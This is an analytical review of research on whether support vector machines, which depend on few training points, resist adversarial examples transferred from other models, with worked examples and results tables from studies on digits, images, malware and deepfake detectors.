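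These results are evidence against the claim that attacks built on one SVM usually fail on another. They do not show whether SVMs are safer than comparable models that depend on all their data, because Charles and colleagues compared SVMs only with neural networks, which differ in many other ways. Testing this would have required a linear model such as logistic regression. They also did not vary the number of support vectors, for example by changing C, to see whether transfer between SVMs changed.

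Both experiments are several years old and cover only linear SVMs on small images of digits. Charles and colleagues named kernels as a subject for further study. Yadav and colleagues have since tested SVMs with Gaussian and Laplacian kernels on a much wider range of data. But they computed their attacks from the gradients or outputs of the model under test, so their results do not measure transfer between SVMs trained on separate samples. A direct test would train linear SVMs and logistic regressions on the same disjoint sets, attack both with FGSM at the same budgets, and record the number of support vectors at several values of C.

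## The case that SVMs are easy targets for attacks from other models

An SVM that resists adversarial examples built on other SVMs may still be an easy target for those built on other kinds of model. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues found that a linear SVM misclassified 91.43% of the examples they had built on a logistic regression. They had included SVMs partly because an SVM's margin might make it robust.

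One could argue that the support vectors are too few to constrain an SVM's decision boundary across much of the input space. In those regions, the boundary may lie closer to ordinary inputs than it would in a model that uses all its training data, and attacks built on a different model could push inputs across it.

Measurements support the claim that adversarial examples made for other models often fool SVMs, but the claim that having few support vectors leaves the boundary poorly constrained is a conjecture. The closest published remark comes from Papernot and colleagues, who write that models that classify ordinary inputs well remain open to attack partly because training points are limited in number and do not always represent the whole range of possible inputs. Their remark is about machine learning in general.

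### Whether few support vectors leave a boundary loose

A training point with zero weight still restricts where an SVM's boundary can go. If the boundary moved close enough to the point, the hinge loss there would rise above zero and the point would become a support vector. Regions with no training data lack this restriction, but kernel ridge regression and neural networks have no data there either.

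Missing information also tends to be harmless in a linear SVM, because a pixel that is black (0) in all the support vectors gets a weight of zero, and an attacker gains nothing by changing it. With a Gaussian kernel, every term in the score shrinks towards zero far from the support vectors, so the score approaches the offset b and the input gradient approaches zero. Distant inputs are then all assigned to the same class, which a large enough perturbation could exploit. But kernel ridge regression with an offset behaves the same way far from its training data.

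The conjecture could still be right, because a training point cannot improve the boundary's position once the boundary clears it by the margin. Suppose inputs have two features and each class has 31 training points. Thirty positive points have a first feature of 4 and a second feature of −1, 0 or 1, with ten points at each value. One odd positive point lies at (1, 1). The negative points are the same with both signs reversed, so thirty have a first feature of −4 and the odd one lies at (−1, −1).

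Among the 60 typical points, only the first feature seems to matter. But an SVM that allows no violations has just the two odd points as support vectors, and its score, f(x) = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, weights both features equally. The typical points all score at least 1.5 in the correct direction, so they have zero weight. Least squares, which uses all 62 points, gives the second feature about a seventh as much weight as the first.

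The typical input (4, 0) is 2.83 from the SVM's boundary and 3.96 from the least-squares boundary. The two weight vectors are 37 degrees apart, so an attack of length 4 along either one moves the input 3.2 towards the other model's boundary. This is enough to cross the SVM's boundary but not the least-squares boundary, so the attack built on least squares transfers to the SVM but the reverse attack fails.

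Stronger regularisation removes the weakness. With C = 0.01, no point can have a weight above 0.01, so the odd pair no longer determines the result. The SVM then uses only the first feature, every typical point lies exactly on the margin, and the input (4, 0) is 4 units from the boundary.

These numbers fit the conjecture, but others would favour the SVM. In the earlier example on a line, moving one distant point from 4 to 9 made least squares misclassify a training point but did not move the SVM's boundary. Geometry alone therefore cannot show whether SVMs trained on real data tilt in directions that make them more vulnerable to transferred attacks.

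### Transfer between different kinds of model in 2016

To measure cross-technique transfer, Papernot and colleagues trained one model of each of their five kinds on all 50,000 of their MNIST training images. They built adversarial examples on each model and tested them on all five models and on an ensemble that gives the five models' most common answer.

This time FGSM at 0.25 per pixel and the SVM attack with ε = 5 both had an average L1 norm of 11.5%. Papernot and colleagues could not scale the attack on the tree to match, and its average was 1.05%.

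If these percentages are shares of the largest possible change, which is 1 in each of 784 pixels, then 11.5% is a total change of about 90. FGSM would reach that total by changing about 360 pixels by 0.25 each, which gives an L2 length of about 4.7. The SVM attack has an L2 length of at most 5, so the two attacks are also similar in size by that measure. This comparison is much fairer than the one between models of the same kind.

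Papernot and colleagues conclude that the deep network and the nearest-neighbour classifier resisted outside examples, while the other models were considerably more vulnerable.

| Target | Training points that affect its predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | Nearly all | Resistant: misclassified 0.82% to 38.27%, depending on the source |
| Nearest neighbour | All, but only the closest one for each input | Resistant |
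| Logistic regression | All | Vulnerable |
| Decision tree | All, through the choice of tests and thresholds | Most vulnerable: 47.20% to 89.29%, depending on the source |
| Linear SVM | Support vectors only | Vulnerable: 91.43% of examples built on logistic regression |

These results do not follow a simple ordering by how much each model depends on its data. The nearest-neighbour classifier resisted the attacks, more because of how it uses its training images than how many it uses. The decision tree also uses all its training images but was the easiest to fool. Logistic regression was vulnerable, like the SVM.

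Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) interpret the results in much the same way in their survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*. They group linear models, SVMs, decision trees and ensembles as more vulnerable to one another's adversarial examples than deep networks are. This grouping gives no evidence that support vectors are the cause.

Logistic regression's vulnerability does not rule out an additional weakness in SVMs. But a difference in the strength of regularisation could also make one of these two linear models easier to fool than the other, regardless of the number of support vectors. Papernot and colleagues trained the logistic regression with 15 passes of gradient descent, and stopping early tends to keep weights small, much as a penalty does. They trained the SVM with a standard software library.

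The contrast between the SVM and the deep network is also less informative than it looks. The matrix of results includes each model's errors on its own adversarial examples, so even the white-box attack fooled the deep network at most 38.27% of the time, and examples made for other models were unlikely to do much better. With the same attack and limit, the small network of Goodfellow and colleagues had an error rate of 89.4%. Both networks learned from all their training data, so the difference must have come from something else, such as their architecture or training.

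The SVM was far easier to fool when the attacker had full knowledge of it. In the tests between models of the same kind, a perturbation of length 1.5 along the correct digit's weight vector was nearly always enough to fool an SVM. An FGSM perturbation of length 4.7 moves an image that far along the weight vector if the angle between the two is no more than about 71 degrees. This calculation is rough because those SVMs had learned from 10,000 images and the perturbation also changes the scores of the other nine digits. Still, an attack from another linear model trained on the same images only has to loosely resemble an attack computed from the SVM itself. The rate of 91.43% is therefore what one would expect when the target is weak in general and large perturbations are allowed.

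The ensemble's results suggest that the resemblance was loose. It misclassified 44.14% of the examples built on logistic regression, while the SVM misclassified 91.43% of them and the tree 87.42%. The SVM and the tree must both have been wrong on at least 78.85%, and logistic regression was presumably wrong on most of its own examples too. If the three had usually agreed on the same wrong digit, they would have outvoted the network and the nearest-neighbour classifier far more often, so they must often have chosen different wrong digits. The attack pushed many images out of the SVM's region for the correct digit without pushing them into its region for the wrong digit that logistic regression chose.

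### Good surrogates and weak targets

A model can be a weak target without being a good surrogate, and the reverse. Two linear models, a and b, in a two-class problem show why. Let θ be the angle between their weight vectors, and let d_a and d_b be the distances from an input to their boundaries. An attack on a with an L2 length of ε moves the input ε·cos θ towards b's boundary, so it fools b if

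ε · cos θ > d_b.

In the other direction, an attack transferred from b fools a if ε·cos θ > d_a. The angle is the same both ways, so any difference between transfer from a to b and transfer from b to a must come from the distances.

A model is a weak target if its boundary lies close to ordinary inputs, as the SVM's did in the two-feature example. It is a good surrogate if its attack direction makes small angles with those of many other models. For non-linear models, the angle varies between inputs and the attack's path also matters, but being a weak target is still distinct from being a good surrogate.

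Papernot and colleagues describe the SVM as a strong source of adversarial examples for other kinds of model, but how well those examples worked depended heavily on the target. Their ranges imply that the decision tree misclassified at least 47.20% of the examples built on the SVM, and the deep network at most 38.27%. A single figure for how well a model works as a surrogate would not show that difference.

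Attackers who lack suitable training data have to train a surrogate on labels from the target. Papernot and colleagues began with 100 test images, labeled them with the target and trained a surrogate on the results. They then made a new image from each one by changing every pixel by 0.1 in a direction taken from the surrogate's gradient. They labeled the new images with the target and trained the surrogate again. Each round doubled the number of images. In a refined version, they reversed the direction of the step every three rounds.

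After nine rounds of the refined version, they counted how often each surrogate gave the same answer as the target on MNIST's test images.

| Target | Agreement with a neural network surrogate | Agreement with a logistic regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 89.28% | 69.20% |
| Logistic regression | 89.16% | 84.01% |
| Nearest neighbour | 85.67% | 71.02% |
| Linear SVM | 83.79% | 82.19% |
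| Decision tree | 61.10% | 34.14% |

Ease of copying does not explain which models were weak targets. The tree was the easiest model to fool even though it was the hardest to copy, and the deep network was the most resistant target even though a neural network surrogate copied it best. The SVM was not unusually easy to copy. A neural network matched the SVM less closely than it matched any other target except the tree, although a logistic regression matched the SVM nearly as well as it matched another logistic regression.

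Papernot and colleagues found that SVMs were very bad at copying other kinds of model. An SVM surrogate agreed with an SVM target on 79.80% of test images, but with a deep network on only 11.98% and with logistic regression on 11.97%, barely better than guessing among ten digits. A linear SVM can represent the same boundaries as a logistic regression, so such low agreement suggests a problem with how the method chose new images for the SVM to learn from. The number of support vectors is an unlikely cause. Papernot and colleagues call for tests of other ways to choose the images. They used only neural networks and logistic regressions as surrogates in their attacks on the classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

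### Attacks from an image network in 2026

More recent results seem at first to be stronger evidence against SVMs. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, built attacks against VGG16, a deep image network, and tested them on simpler classifiers. They used small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as ships and dogs, and enlarged them to 64 × 64 pixels.

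The simpler classifiers received histograms of oriented gradients, which summarize the edges in an image, instead of pixels. The method divides a greyscale image into small cells and records how strongly edges run in each of several directions within each cell. The baseline configuration, C1, used 64 cells and six directions, so 384 numbers described each image. Hsain and colleagues wanted to know whether such a coarse summary would filter out adversarial perturbations.

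An SVM with a Gaussian kernel appears to be far more fragile than either a linear SVM or a classifier that takes a vote among the three nearest neighbours. Under FGSM with a limit of 4/255 per pixel, its accuracy fell from 74.3% to 31.0%, a loss of 43.3 percentage points. The nearest-neighbour classifier lost 23.9 points, and the linear SVM lost 14.6.

But Hsain and colleagues tested each classifier on perturbed copies of the images they had trained it on. They explain that the fall in accuracy mattered more to them than its absolute level. However, a classifier can do well on its training images by memorising them, so a perturbation may lower its accuracy just by making the images less familiar.

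Their cross-validation results show how much memorisation there was. In cross-validation, a model learns from part of the data and classifies the rest.

| Target (configuration C1) | Unseen images, no attack | Training images, no attack | Training images, FGSM at 4/255 | Training images, FGSM at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SVM | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 13.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 13.9% |
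| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 17.7% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 14.9% |

The kernel SVM was 40.9 points more accurate on its training images than on unseen ones. After the smaller attack, its accuracy on the training images was only 2.4 points below its accuracy on clean unseen images. Most of the drop could therefore come from losing the benefit of memorising the training images. The nearest-neighbour classifier was still more accurate on attacked training images than on clean unseen ones.

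A small shift to a training image can undo the benefit that either classifier gets from memorising it. In a Gaussian kernel SVM, each support vector adds most to its own class's score at its exact location, and any displacement weakens that contribution, whether or not an attacker chose the direction. In the nearest-neighbour classifier, a training image is its own closest neighbour and supplies one of the three votes. After a small perturbation, the original may still be among the three closest images, which would explain why the classifier kept some of its advantage.

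Subtracting each attacked score from the score on unseen images is also an unfair measure of vulnerability, because the classifiers may still benefit from having memorised the attacked images. By this measure, the linear SVM would be the most fragile model at 4/255, with a loss of 13.9 points, and the nearest-neighbour classifier would do slightly better under attack than without one. The ranking of the models therefore depends on the baseline. A fair test would attack images that the classifiers had never seen.

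A control with random noise of the same size would also have helped to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of disturbing a memorised image. Charles and colleagues used such a control when they tested SVMs on examples from neural networks, but Hsain and colleagues describe none. Their comparison of two attacks makes the omission more serious. They used both FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), which took ten smaller steps from a random starting point within the same limit. PGD cut the accuracy of VGG16 itself to about 1%, compared with about 18% for FGSM, but FGSM did more damage to the simpler classifiers in all 32 combinations of model and configuration.

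Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD exploits features specific to VGG16 that the edge histograms discard. They may be right, but the explanation could be simpler. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full limit, while PGD can change many pixels by less, so FGSM usually moves the image farther. If accuracy falls mainly because images move away from their memorised positions, FGSM would lower it more even if its direction were no better than random.

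The same problem affects the study's comparison with AlexNet, an older image network. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 90% to about 77% under FGSM and about 83% under PGD. But the 90% was measured on training images. On test images it scored 84%, only about a point above the PGD result.

Lost memorisation cannot explain all the damage in the study. At 8/255, the kernel SVM's accuracy fell to 13.2%, which was 20.2 points below its accuracy on unseen images, and the nearest-neighbour classifier's fell to 13 points below its own. The linear SVM gives clearer evidence, even at 4/255. Its accuracy was nearly the same on training images as on unseen ones, so it had memorised almost nothing, and its fall to 27.4% probably reflects real harm from the perturbations.

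It is uncertain how much of that harm depended on the attack's direction, because edge histograms can be sensitive to any kind of noise. Configuration C1 rescales each cell by its own overall edge strength, so in a smooth patch of sky, where real edges are faint, slight noise can determine the directions that the histogram records. When Hsain and colleagues rescaled cells in blocks of nine, the kernel SVM kept an accuracy of 59.8% under FGSM at 4/255, compared with 31.0% in C1. The nearest-neighbour classifier reached 59.7%. The attack still lowered its accuracy by less than the kernel SVM's, but it started from a lower accuracy on the clean training images, 71.6% against 86.2%.

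These SVMs also did not depend on few training points. At the exact solution of the standard SVM problem, any training image that a ten-class model misclassifies is a support vector of at least one of the two-class SVMs inside it. The kernel SVM in C1 misclassified 25.7% of its 50,000 training images, so at least 12,850 of them should have been support vectors. The linear SVM misclassified 58%, so it should have had at least 29,000. Attacks on these two models would therefore not show how vulnerable an SVM is when its boundary depends on only a small share of its data, even with unseen test images and a control for noise.

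## The case that gradients matter more than the number of training points

Demontis and colleagues explain the damage from a transferred attack by how steeply the target's loss rises around an input and how closely the surrogate's steepest direction matches the target's. Their explanation does not include the number of training points a model depends on, so an attack would do equal damage to an SVM with 50 support vectors and a dense kernel model if these two quantities were the same for both.

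The mathematics supports this account for small perturbations, and experiments on handwritten digits fit it fairly well. But an SVM's gradient is computed from its support vectors, so their number could still matter indirectly.

### How much a transferred attack raises the loss

Let g be the target's input gradient at x, and ĝ the surrogate's. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε moves the input in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss fastest:

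δ = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖.

Dividing by ‖ĝ‖ leaves only the direction of the surrogate's gradient, so its size has no effect on the perturbation. If the target's loss is close to a straight slope near x, the perturbation raises it by about δ · g. Substituting for δ gives

increase in the target's loss ≈ ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε · ‖g‖ · R,

where R is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between ĝ and g. In a white-box attack the surrogate is the target itself, so R = 1 and the increase is ε‖g‖. No cosine exceeds 1, which makes this the upper limit for any transferred attack. R is therefore the share of the white-box increase that survives the transfer. (Other perturbation norms call for another measure of gradient size.)

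Demontis and colleagues use −y·f(x) as the attacker's loss, so a rise in the loss is an equal fall in y·f(x). The target makes a mistake when

ε · ‖g‖ · R > y·f(x).

For a linear model, ‖g‖ is the length of the weight vector w. Dividing both sides by ‖w‖ gives the condition from the previous section, that ε·cos θ must exceed the distance to the boundary. In a linear SVM the margin is 1/‖w‖, so a wide margin is equivalent to a small gradient. This account is therefore consistent with the suggestion by Papernot and colleagues that margins protect SVMs.

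Comparing gradient sizes can be misleading when models score inputs on different scales. Doubling w and b doubles both the gradient and the score but doesn't change any predictions. Demontis and colleagues therefore compare gradient sizes only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. Alignment is a cosine, so this scaling doesn't affect it.

### Equal gradients, different numbers of training points

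Suppose an SVM trained on 1,000 points has only two support vectors, a positive one at (0.3, 0.4) and a negative one at (−0.3, −0.4). Each has a weight of 2, so w = (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. A kernel ridge regression with a linear kernel gives non-zero weight to all 1,000 of its own training points and has w = (1.2, −1.6), also of length 2. The attacker's surrogate is a linear model with w = (3, 0). Its alignment with each target is 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees.

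Both targets give the input (0.5, 0) a score of 0.6 and correctly classify it as positive. With a budget of 0.4, the attacker moves it to (0.1, 0). Both scores fall by 0.4 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.48, to 0.12, and both models still classify it correctly. With a budget of 0.6, the scores fall by 0.72, to −0.12, and both models misclassify it. A white-box attack on either model would need a budget of just over 0.3 to succeed.

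The same attack breaks both boundaries at the same budget, even though they run in different directions and one depends on 500 times as many training points as the other.

### Surrogates that vary with their training data

Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, which concerns only the surrogate. If its loss at a given input would have been very different with another training sample, an attack that exploits this loss may not work on other models. They measure this as the variance of the surrogate's loss ℓ over possible training sets D:

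V = E_D[ℓ²] − (E_D[ℓ])².

The variance V does not appear in the formula for the loss increase, but it can reduce transfer by turning the surrogate's gradient away from the target's. In a non-linear surrogate, it can also create local peaks in the loss that other models lack, and attacks get stuck there. A linear surrogate has no such peaks, so V affects transfer only by changing the gradient's direction. Like gradient size, V can be compared only between models trained with the same learning algorithm.

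*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attack can transfer less well when it follows its surrogate's loss too closely. The benchmark tested attacks built on ResNet-50, an image network, against seven other networks and five defenses. Replacing the single step of FGSM with ten smaller ones raised the success rate against ResNet-50 itself from 49.2% to 99.6%, but lowered average success against the other twelve targets from about 29% to 22%. Carrying over momentum from earlier steps raised that average to 33%, and also averaging the gradient over nearby inputs raised it to 49%. The gradient averaging may help because it smooths out irregularities in the surrogate's loss.

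### Results on handwritten digits

To test their account, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell 8s from 9s in MNIST. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on a different 5,900. The attacks had L2 budgets of up to 5, and the results are averages over ten different splits of the data.

They trained each kind of model with weak and with strong regularisation. Ridge regression in the table is the linear form of kernel ridge regression. The middle column is an average over all ten surrogates, calculated from their results for each pair. The last column is their own average over twelve targets, including two random forests.

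| Model | Error under white-box attack, ε = 1 | Average error as a target of transferred attacks, ε = 2 | Average error caused as a surrogate, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, weak (C = 100) | 96% | 56% | 22% |
| Linear SVM, strong (C = 0.01) | 19% | 40% | 69% |
| Logistic regression, weak (C = 10) | 89% | 57% | 31% |
| Logistic regression, strong (C = 1) | 60% | 55% | 51% |
| Ridge regression, weak | 100% | 68% | 21% |
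| Ridge regression, strong | 83% | 62% | 43% |
| Gaussian-kernel SVM, weak (C = 100) | 17% | 31% | 57% |
| Gaussian-kernel SVM, strong (C = 1) | 10% | 27% | 68% |
| Neural network, weak | 31% | 43% | 56% |
| Neural network, strong | 21% | 37% | 66% |

With every learning method, stronger regularisation gave smaller gradients, lower white-box error and a better surrogate. The p-values for both white-box error and success as a surrogate are below 0.01, which a two-sided test on ten repetitions gives only if all ten show a difference in the same direction. Strongly regularised surrogates also had a less variable loss, and they needed little data. Attacks crafted on the strongly regularised linear SVM still caused an average error of 64% when it was trained on a fifth of the training images.

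Weak regularisation made logistic and ridge regression easier to fool, even though both give weight to nearly every training point at either setting. The linear SVM was also much easier to fool with C = 100 than with C = 0.01. It probably depended on fewer points at C = 100, since a larger C usually leaves an SVM with fewer support vectors, but the logistic and ridge results suggest that this may not explain its vulnerability. The difference was larger for the SVM, but its two values of C were 10,000 times apart, compared with ten times for logistic regression.

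The linear SVMs were not unusually vulnerable to transferred attacks either. Their average errors were 56% and 40%, compared with 55% to 68% for the four dense linear models. The Gaussian-kernel SVMs had the lowest error of all. These comparisons are rough, because Demontis and colleagues did not match the strength of regularisation across methods or report how many support vectors their SVMs had.

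Some of their results compare SVMs with dense linear models at the same budget, which is close to the test missing from the earlier experiments on transfer between SVMs. In each row below, the surrogate and the target are the same kind of model with the same regularisation, trained on separate images.

| Surrogate and target | Gradient alignment | Target error, ε = 2 | Target error, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
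| Linear SVM, weak | 0.14 | 27% | 83% |
| Linear SVM, strong | 0.88 | 70% | 100% |
| Logistic regression, weak | 0.25 | 40% | 97% |
| Logistic regression, strong | 0.51 | 64% | 100% |
| Ridge regression, weak | 0.18 | 46% | 98% |
| Ridge regression, strong | 0.47 | 81% | 100% |

Two weakly regularised SVMs trained on separate samples had an alignment of only 0.14, an angle of about 82 degrees. Separate samples can therefore give SVMs very different boundaries, as the case for protection assumes. But two weakly regularised ridge regressions, which use all their data, were nearly as far apart, at about 80 degrees. With strong regularisation, the angle between two SVMs shrank to about 28 degrees, even though they still shared no training images.

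The different boundaries partly protected the weakly regularised SVMs at ε = 2 but gave little protection at ε = 5. This supports the earlier explanation of the 2016 results, in which the perturbations transferred between SVMs had a length of only 1.5.

Gradient size also explains why attacks between some pairs of models worked much better in one direction. At ε = 2, attacks from the strongly regularised linear SVM gave the weakly regularised one an error rate of 80%, while attacks in the other direction gave an error rate of 11%. The alignment was about the same both ways, at 0.32 and 0.35. The main difference was that the weakly regularised SVM, as a target, had larger gradients, so the same change to an input changed its score more.

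Across the 100 pairs of surrogate and target with usable gradients, alignment had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with the ratio of error under transferred attack to error under white-box attack. The formula predicts this relation, though the 100 pairs come from only ten kinds of model and are far from independent. Demontis and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between alignment and the similarity of the transferred and white-box perturbations. That result is less informative because, for a linear model, the best L2 perturbation points in the gradient's direction, apart from limits on pixel values.

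The random forests, which take a vote among 30 decision trees, have no gradient, so this explanation doesn't cover them. Attacks transferred from the other models still gave them error rates of 47% to 57% at ε = 2. One tree checked whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack changed that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

### Malware and faces

The second dataset, DREBIN, contains about 120,000 legitimate Android apps and 5,000 malicious ones. Each feature records whether an app contains a particular item, such as a permission or a suspicious web address. Demontis and colleagues kept 5,000 features and let the attacker add as many as 30 of them to a malicious app but remove none, so that the app would still work.

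Strong regularisation again produced better surrogates. With 30 added features, attacks from the weakly regularised linear SVM caused an average error of 43%, and those from the strongly regularised one 62%. With weak and strong regularisation, the figures were 53% and 64% for logistic regression, 25% and 44% for ridge regression, 51% and 62% for the Gaussian-kernel SVM, and 58% and 62% for neural networks. The correlation between alignment and the ratio of transferred to white-box error was 0.69, lower than on the digits.

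Giving weight to all the training data did not by itself determine how vulnerable a model was to transferred attacks. Logistic regression and ridge regression both use all of it, but attacks from the strongly regularised linear SVM succeeded against logistic regression 93% of the time. They succeeded against the two versions of ridge regression only 16% and 25% of the time, compared with a miss rate of 8% without an attack. Although white-box attacks with 30 features fooled both ridge models every time, the SVM's gradient was poorly aligned with theirs (0.03 and 0.12).

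The random forests were far more robust here, with error rates of at most 15%, because adding a few features is unlikely to affect every tree.

The third dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, contains photographs of famous people. Demontis and colleagues used it only for poisoning, in which the attacker adds harmful examples to the training data. Support vectors play a direct part in poisoning because the gradient an attacker follows to improve a poisoning point is proportional to the weight α the SVM gives that point. A point that is not a support vector has zero weight, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. An adversarial example has no such weight because it is a new input, not a training point.

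Gradient alignment was a weaker predictor of how well poisoning attacks transferred. On the face data, its correlation with the ratio of transferred to white-box error was 0.31, and strong regularisation made no clear difference to how well surrogates worked. The poisoning results extend the mathematics to another kind of attack, but they are weak evidence about adversarial examples.

### Support vectors still shape the gradient

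The formula gives the damage for a pair of gradients, regardless of what produced them. In an SVM, the support vectors and their weights completely determine the gradient. If depending on fewer points made the gradient larger, or aligned it more closely with the gradients of common surrogates, the number of points would affect transfer and the formula would still hold.

There is even a simple link between the number of support vectors and the size of the gradient. If a linear SVM has s support vectors and no training input is longer than r, the cap of C on each weight gives

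‖w‖ ≤ C · s · r.

With C = 0.01, 50 support vectors and image vectors no longer than 10, the gradient cannot be longer than 5. Halving the number of support vectors at the same C halves this limit, but this is only weak evidence in favour of point-sparse models, because terms from the two classes partly cancel and the real value is usually far below the limit. The limit is also of little use for predicting the effect of changing C, since a larger C raises the limit on each weight while usually reducing the number of support vectors. In a kernel model, the gradient also depends on the length scale.

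In the earlier example with two features and 62 training points, reducing C to 0.01 gave the SVM more support vectors, but it also shortened the gradient from 0.71 to 0.25 and turned it by 45 degrees. An experimenter who recorded only C and the transfer rate could not tell which of these changes affected transfer.

Measuring robustness by gradient size alone would also overstate the gain. The gradient shrank by a factor of 2.8, but the score of the typical input (4, 0) fell from 2 to 1, so that input's distance to the boundary grew by a factor of only 1.4.

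### Large perturbations and curved models

The formula treats the target's loss as a straight slope. For a linear model and a loss of −y·f(x), this is exact at any distance. For a curved model, the next term in the expansion is

½ · δᵀHδ,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of rates at which the gradient changes as each input feature changes. This term grows with the square of the perturbation. Suppose ‖g‖ = 2, R = 0.6 and the gradient changes at a rate of 10 along the attack direction. The straight slope gives an increase of 1.2ε and the curvature adds 5ε². At ε = 0.02 the extra term is about 8% of the first, but at ε = 0.24 the two are equal. Curvature in the opposite direction would cancel the attack's effect at that point.

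Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, give a lower bound on the probability of transfer that accounts for curvature. The bound rises when the surrogate's and target's gradients are more alike and when the models are smoother, meaning that their gradients change less from one input to the next. They found that these two advantages can conflict. When they trained image networks on adversarial examples, a larger budget made the networks smoother but made their gradients less similar to those of ordinary targets. Networks trained with a small budget therefore made better surrogates than ordinary networks, but the benefit disappeared at larger budgets.

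This partly conflicts with the advice of Demontis and colleagues to choose strongly regularised surrogates. Their advice holds on average for the models they tested, most of which were linear or had small gradients that changed slowly. With deep networks, a training method that smooths the loss can also make the surrogate's gradient less similar to the target's.

Attacks on kernel SVMs can also have effects that a constant gradient would not predict. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (Islam and Shihavuddin, 2026) tested systems that detect cyberattacks on power grids, including two kinds of kernel SVM. Both kinds performed better under some white-box attacks when the attack budget was larger. Islam and Shihavuddin take this as a sign that the attack had not found the best perturbation, which would have been easy to find if the gradient were constant.

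One of these SVMs, which used a kernel from a simulated quantum computer, scored 0.56 before any attack, compared with 0.50 for guessing. It looked robust to a transferred attack, which lowered its score only to 0.52, but a white-box attack lowered it to 0.01. Islam and Shihavuddin also found that attacks between a neural network and a quantum classifier transferred over four times more strongly in one direction than in the other because the surrogate was poorly fitted. Fitting it correctly removed the difference, so one-sided transfer can reflect poor training of one model rather than a lasting difference between two kinds of model.

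### Transfer between neural networks since 2025

Newer research has mostly examined which networks make good surrogates for other networks. It shows which other similarities between models can make attacks transfer, but it does not test point-sparsity, because none of these studies varies how many training points a model depends on.

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared ordinary image networks with ones trained on adversarial examples. They built attacks on four small networks of each type and tested those attacks on eight larger networks of each type. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means the attacks transferred better.

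| Surrogate | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Attacks made with adversarially trained surrogates did more damage to both types of target. Awad and colleagues suggest that such training makes networks rely more on features they all share, such as the head and body of an ostrich, and less on fine texture. Their evidence is images showing which pixels influenced a few networks' outputs, but they did not measure gradient alignment.

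They trained with a small budget of 2/255 per pixel, so their result fits the findings of Zhang and colleagues. It does not show that making a model more robust always makes it a better surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* found no such rule among defended classifiers.

Awad and colleagues used a much larger attack budget, 16/255. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* warns that untargeted attacks of this size can lower accuracy simply by distorting the image, even if the models share no weakness, so its main tests use 4/255. It also divides the success rate of a transferred attack by that of a white-box attack on the same target, much as Demontis and colleagues did with error rates. Otherwise, a well-aligned surrogate could look poor just because the target is robust. The study found that robustly trained networks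 with different architectures could share weaknesses, while attacks transferred poorly between a robust and an ordinary network with the same architecture.

Similar internal representations may also help attacks transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that language models fine-tuned from the same starting model represented 100 sample prompts very similarly, and that attacks on those representations could transfer between them. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) propose using such similarity to choose surrogates for security tests, including both similar and dissimilar ones to cover more of a target's possible weaknesses. They have not tested the method.

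Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) make the most systematic comparison in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 networks to recognise manipulated images of faces, using every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They then tested all 3,540 pairings of a surrogate with a different target, using AutoAttack, which combines several standard methods, and CW-EOT, which looks for perturbations that still work after small rotations, shifts and other changes to the image.

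The table shows how many percentage points transfer success increased when the surrogate and target shared a property. Each comparison held other relevant properties fixed.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad type of network | 3.73 | 7.12 |

Sharing a network design mattered most for AutoAttack, while sharing pretraining and training data mattered most for CW-EOT. A single measure of alignment at the original image might therefore not predict transfer equally well for both attacks. Mamede and colleagues did not measure gradients, and they trained each detector only once, so they could not check how much the results vary between training runs.

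Average transfer rates also greatly understated the risk. The average success rate was only 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT. But when an attacker could try examples from many surrogates and both attacks, at least one worked on 64.48% of images for the average target. That figure excludes surrogates that shared the target's network design or were trained on all of its training data.

The effect of shared training data is weak evidence that models with different support vectors resist each other's attacks, because the detectors trained on different data had learned from different kinds of manipulation, such as swapped faces and wholly synthetic ones. Two SVMs trained on separate samples of the same digits differ much less in what they have to learn, even if they share no support vectors.

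## Whether SVMs and neural networks share the same weak directions

The case for protection holds only if models with different support vectors are weak in different directions. A weak direction is one in which a single small perturbation, reversed for the other class, changes a model's answer on most inputs. Charles and colleagues proved that linear classifiers that fit the same data share an attack direction, so they do not meet this condition. Neural networks have curved boundaries and could differ more, but several theorems since 2022 have shown that, on some kinds of data, training gives them the same weak direction as a linear SVM.

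### Margin maximisation in neural networks

The theorems concern two-layer networks of the form

N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

Each term is a neuron, which is active only where wⱼ·x + bⱼ is above zero. The function max(0, z) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. These networks are homogeneous, meaning scaling all the parameters by the same factor only rescales the output. For example, tripling every weight and offset multiplies the output by nine but changes no prediction, so classification depends only on the direction of the parameter vector θ.

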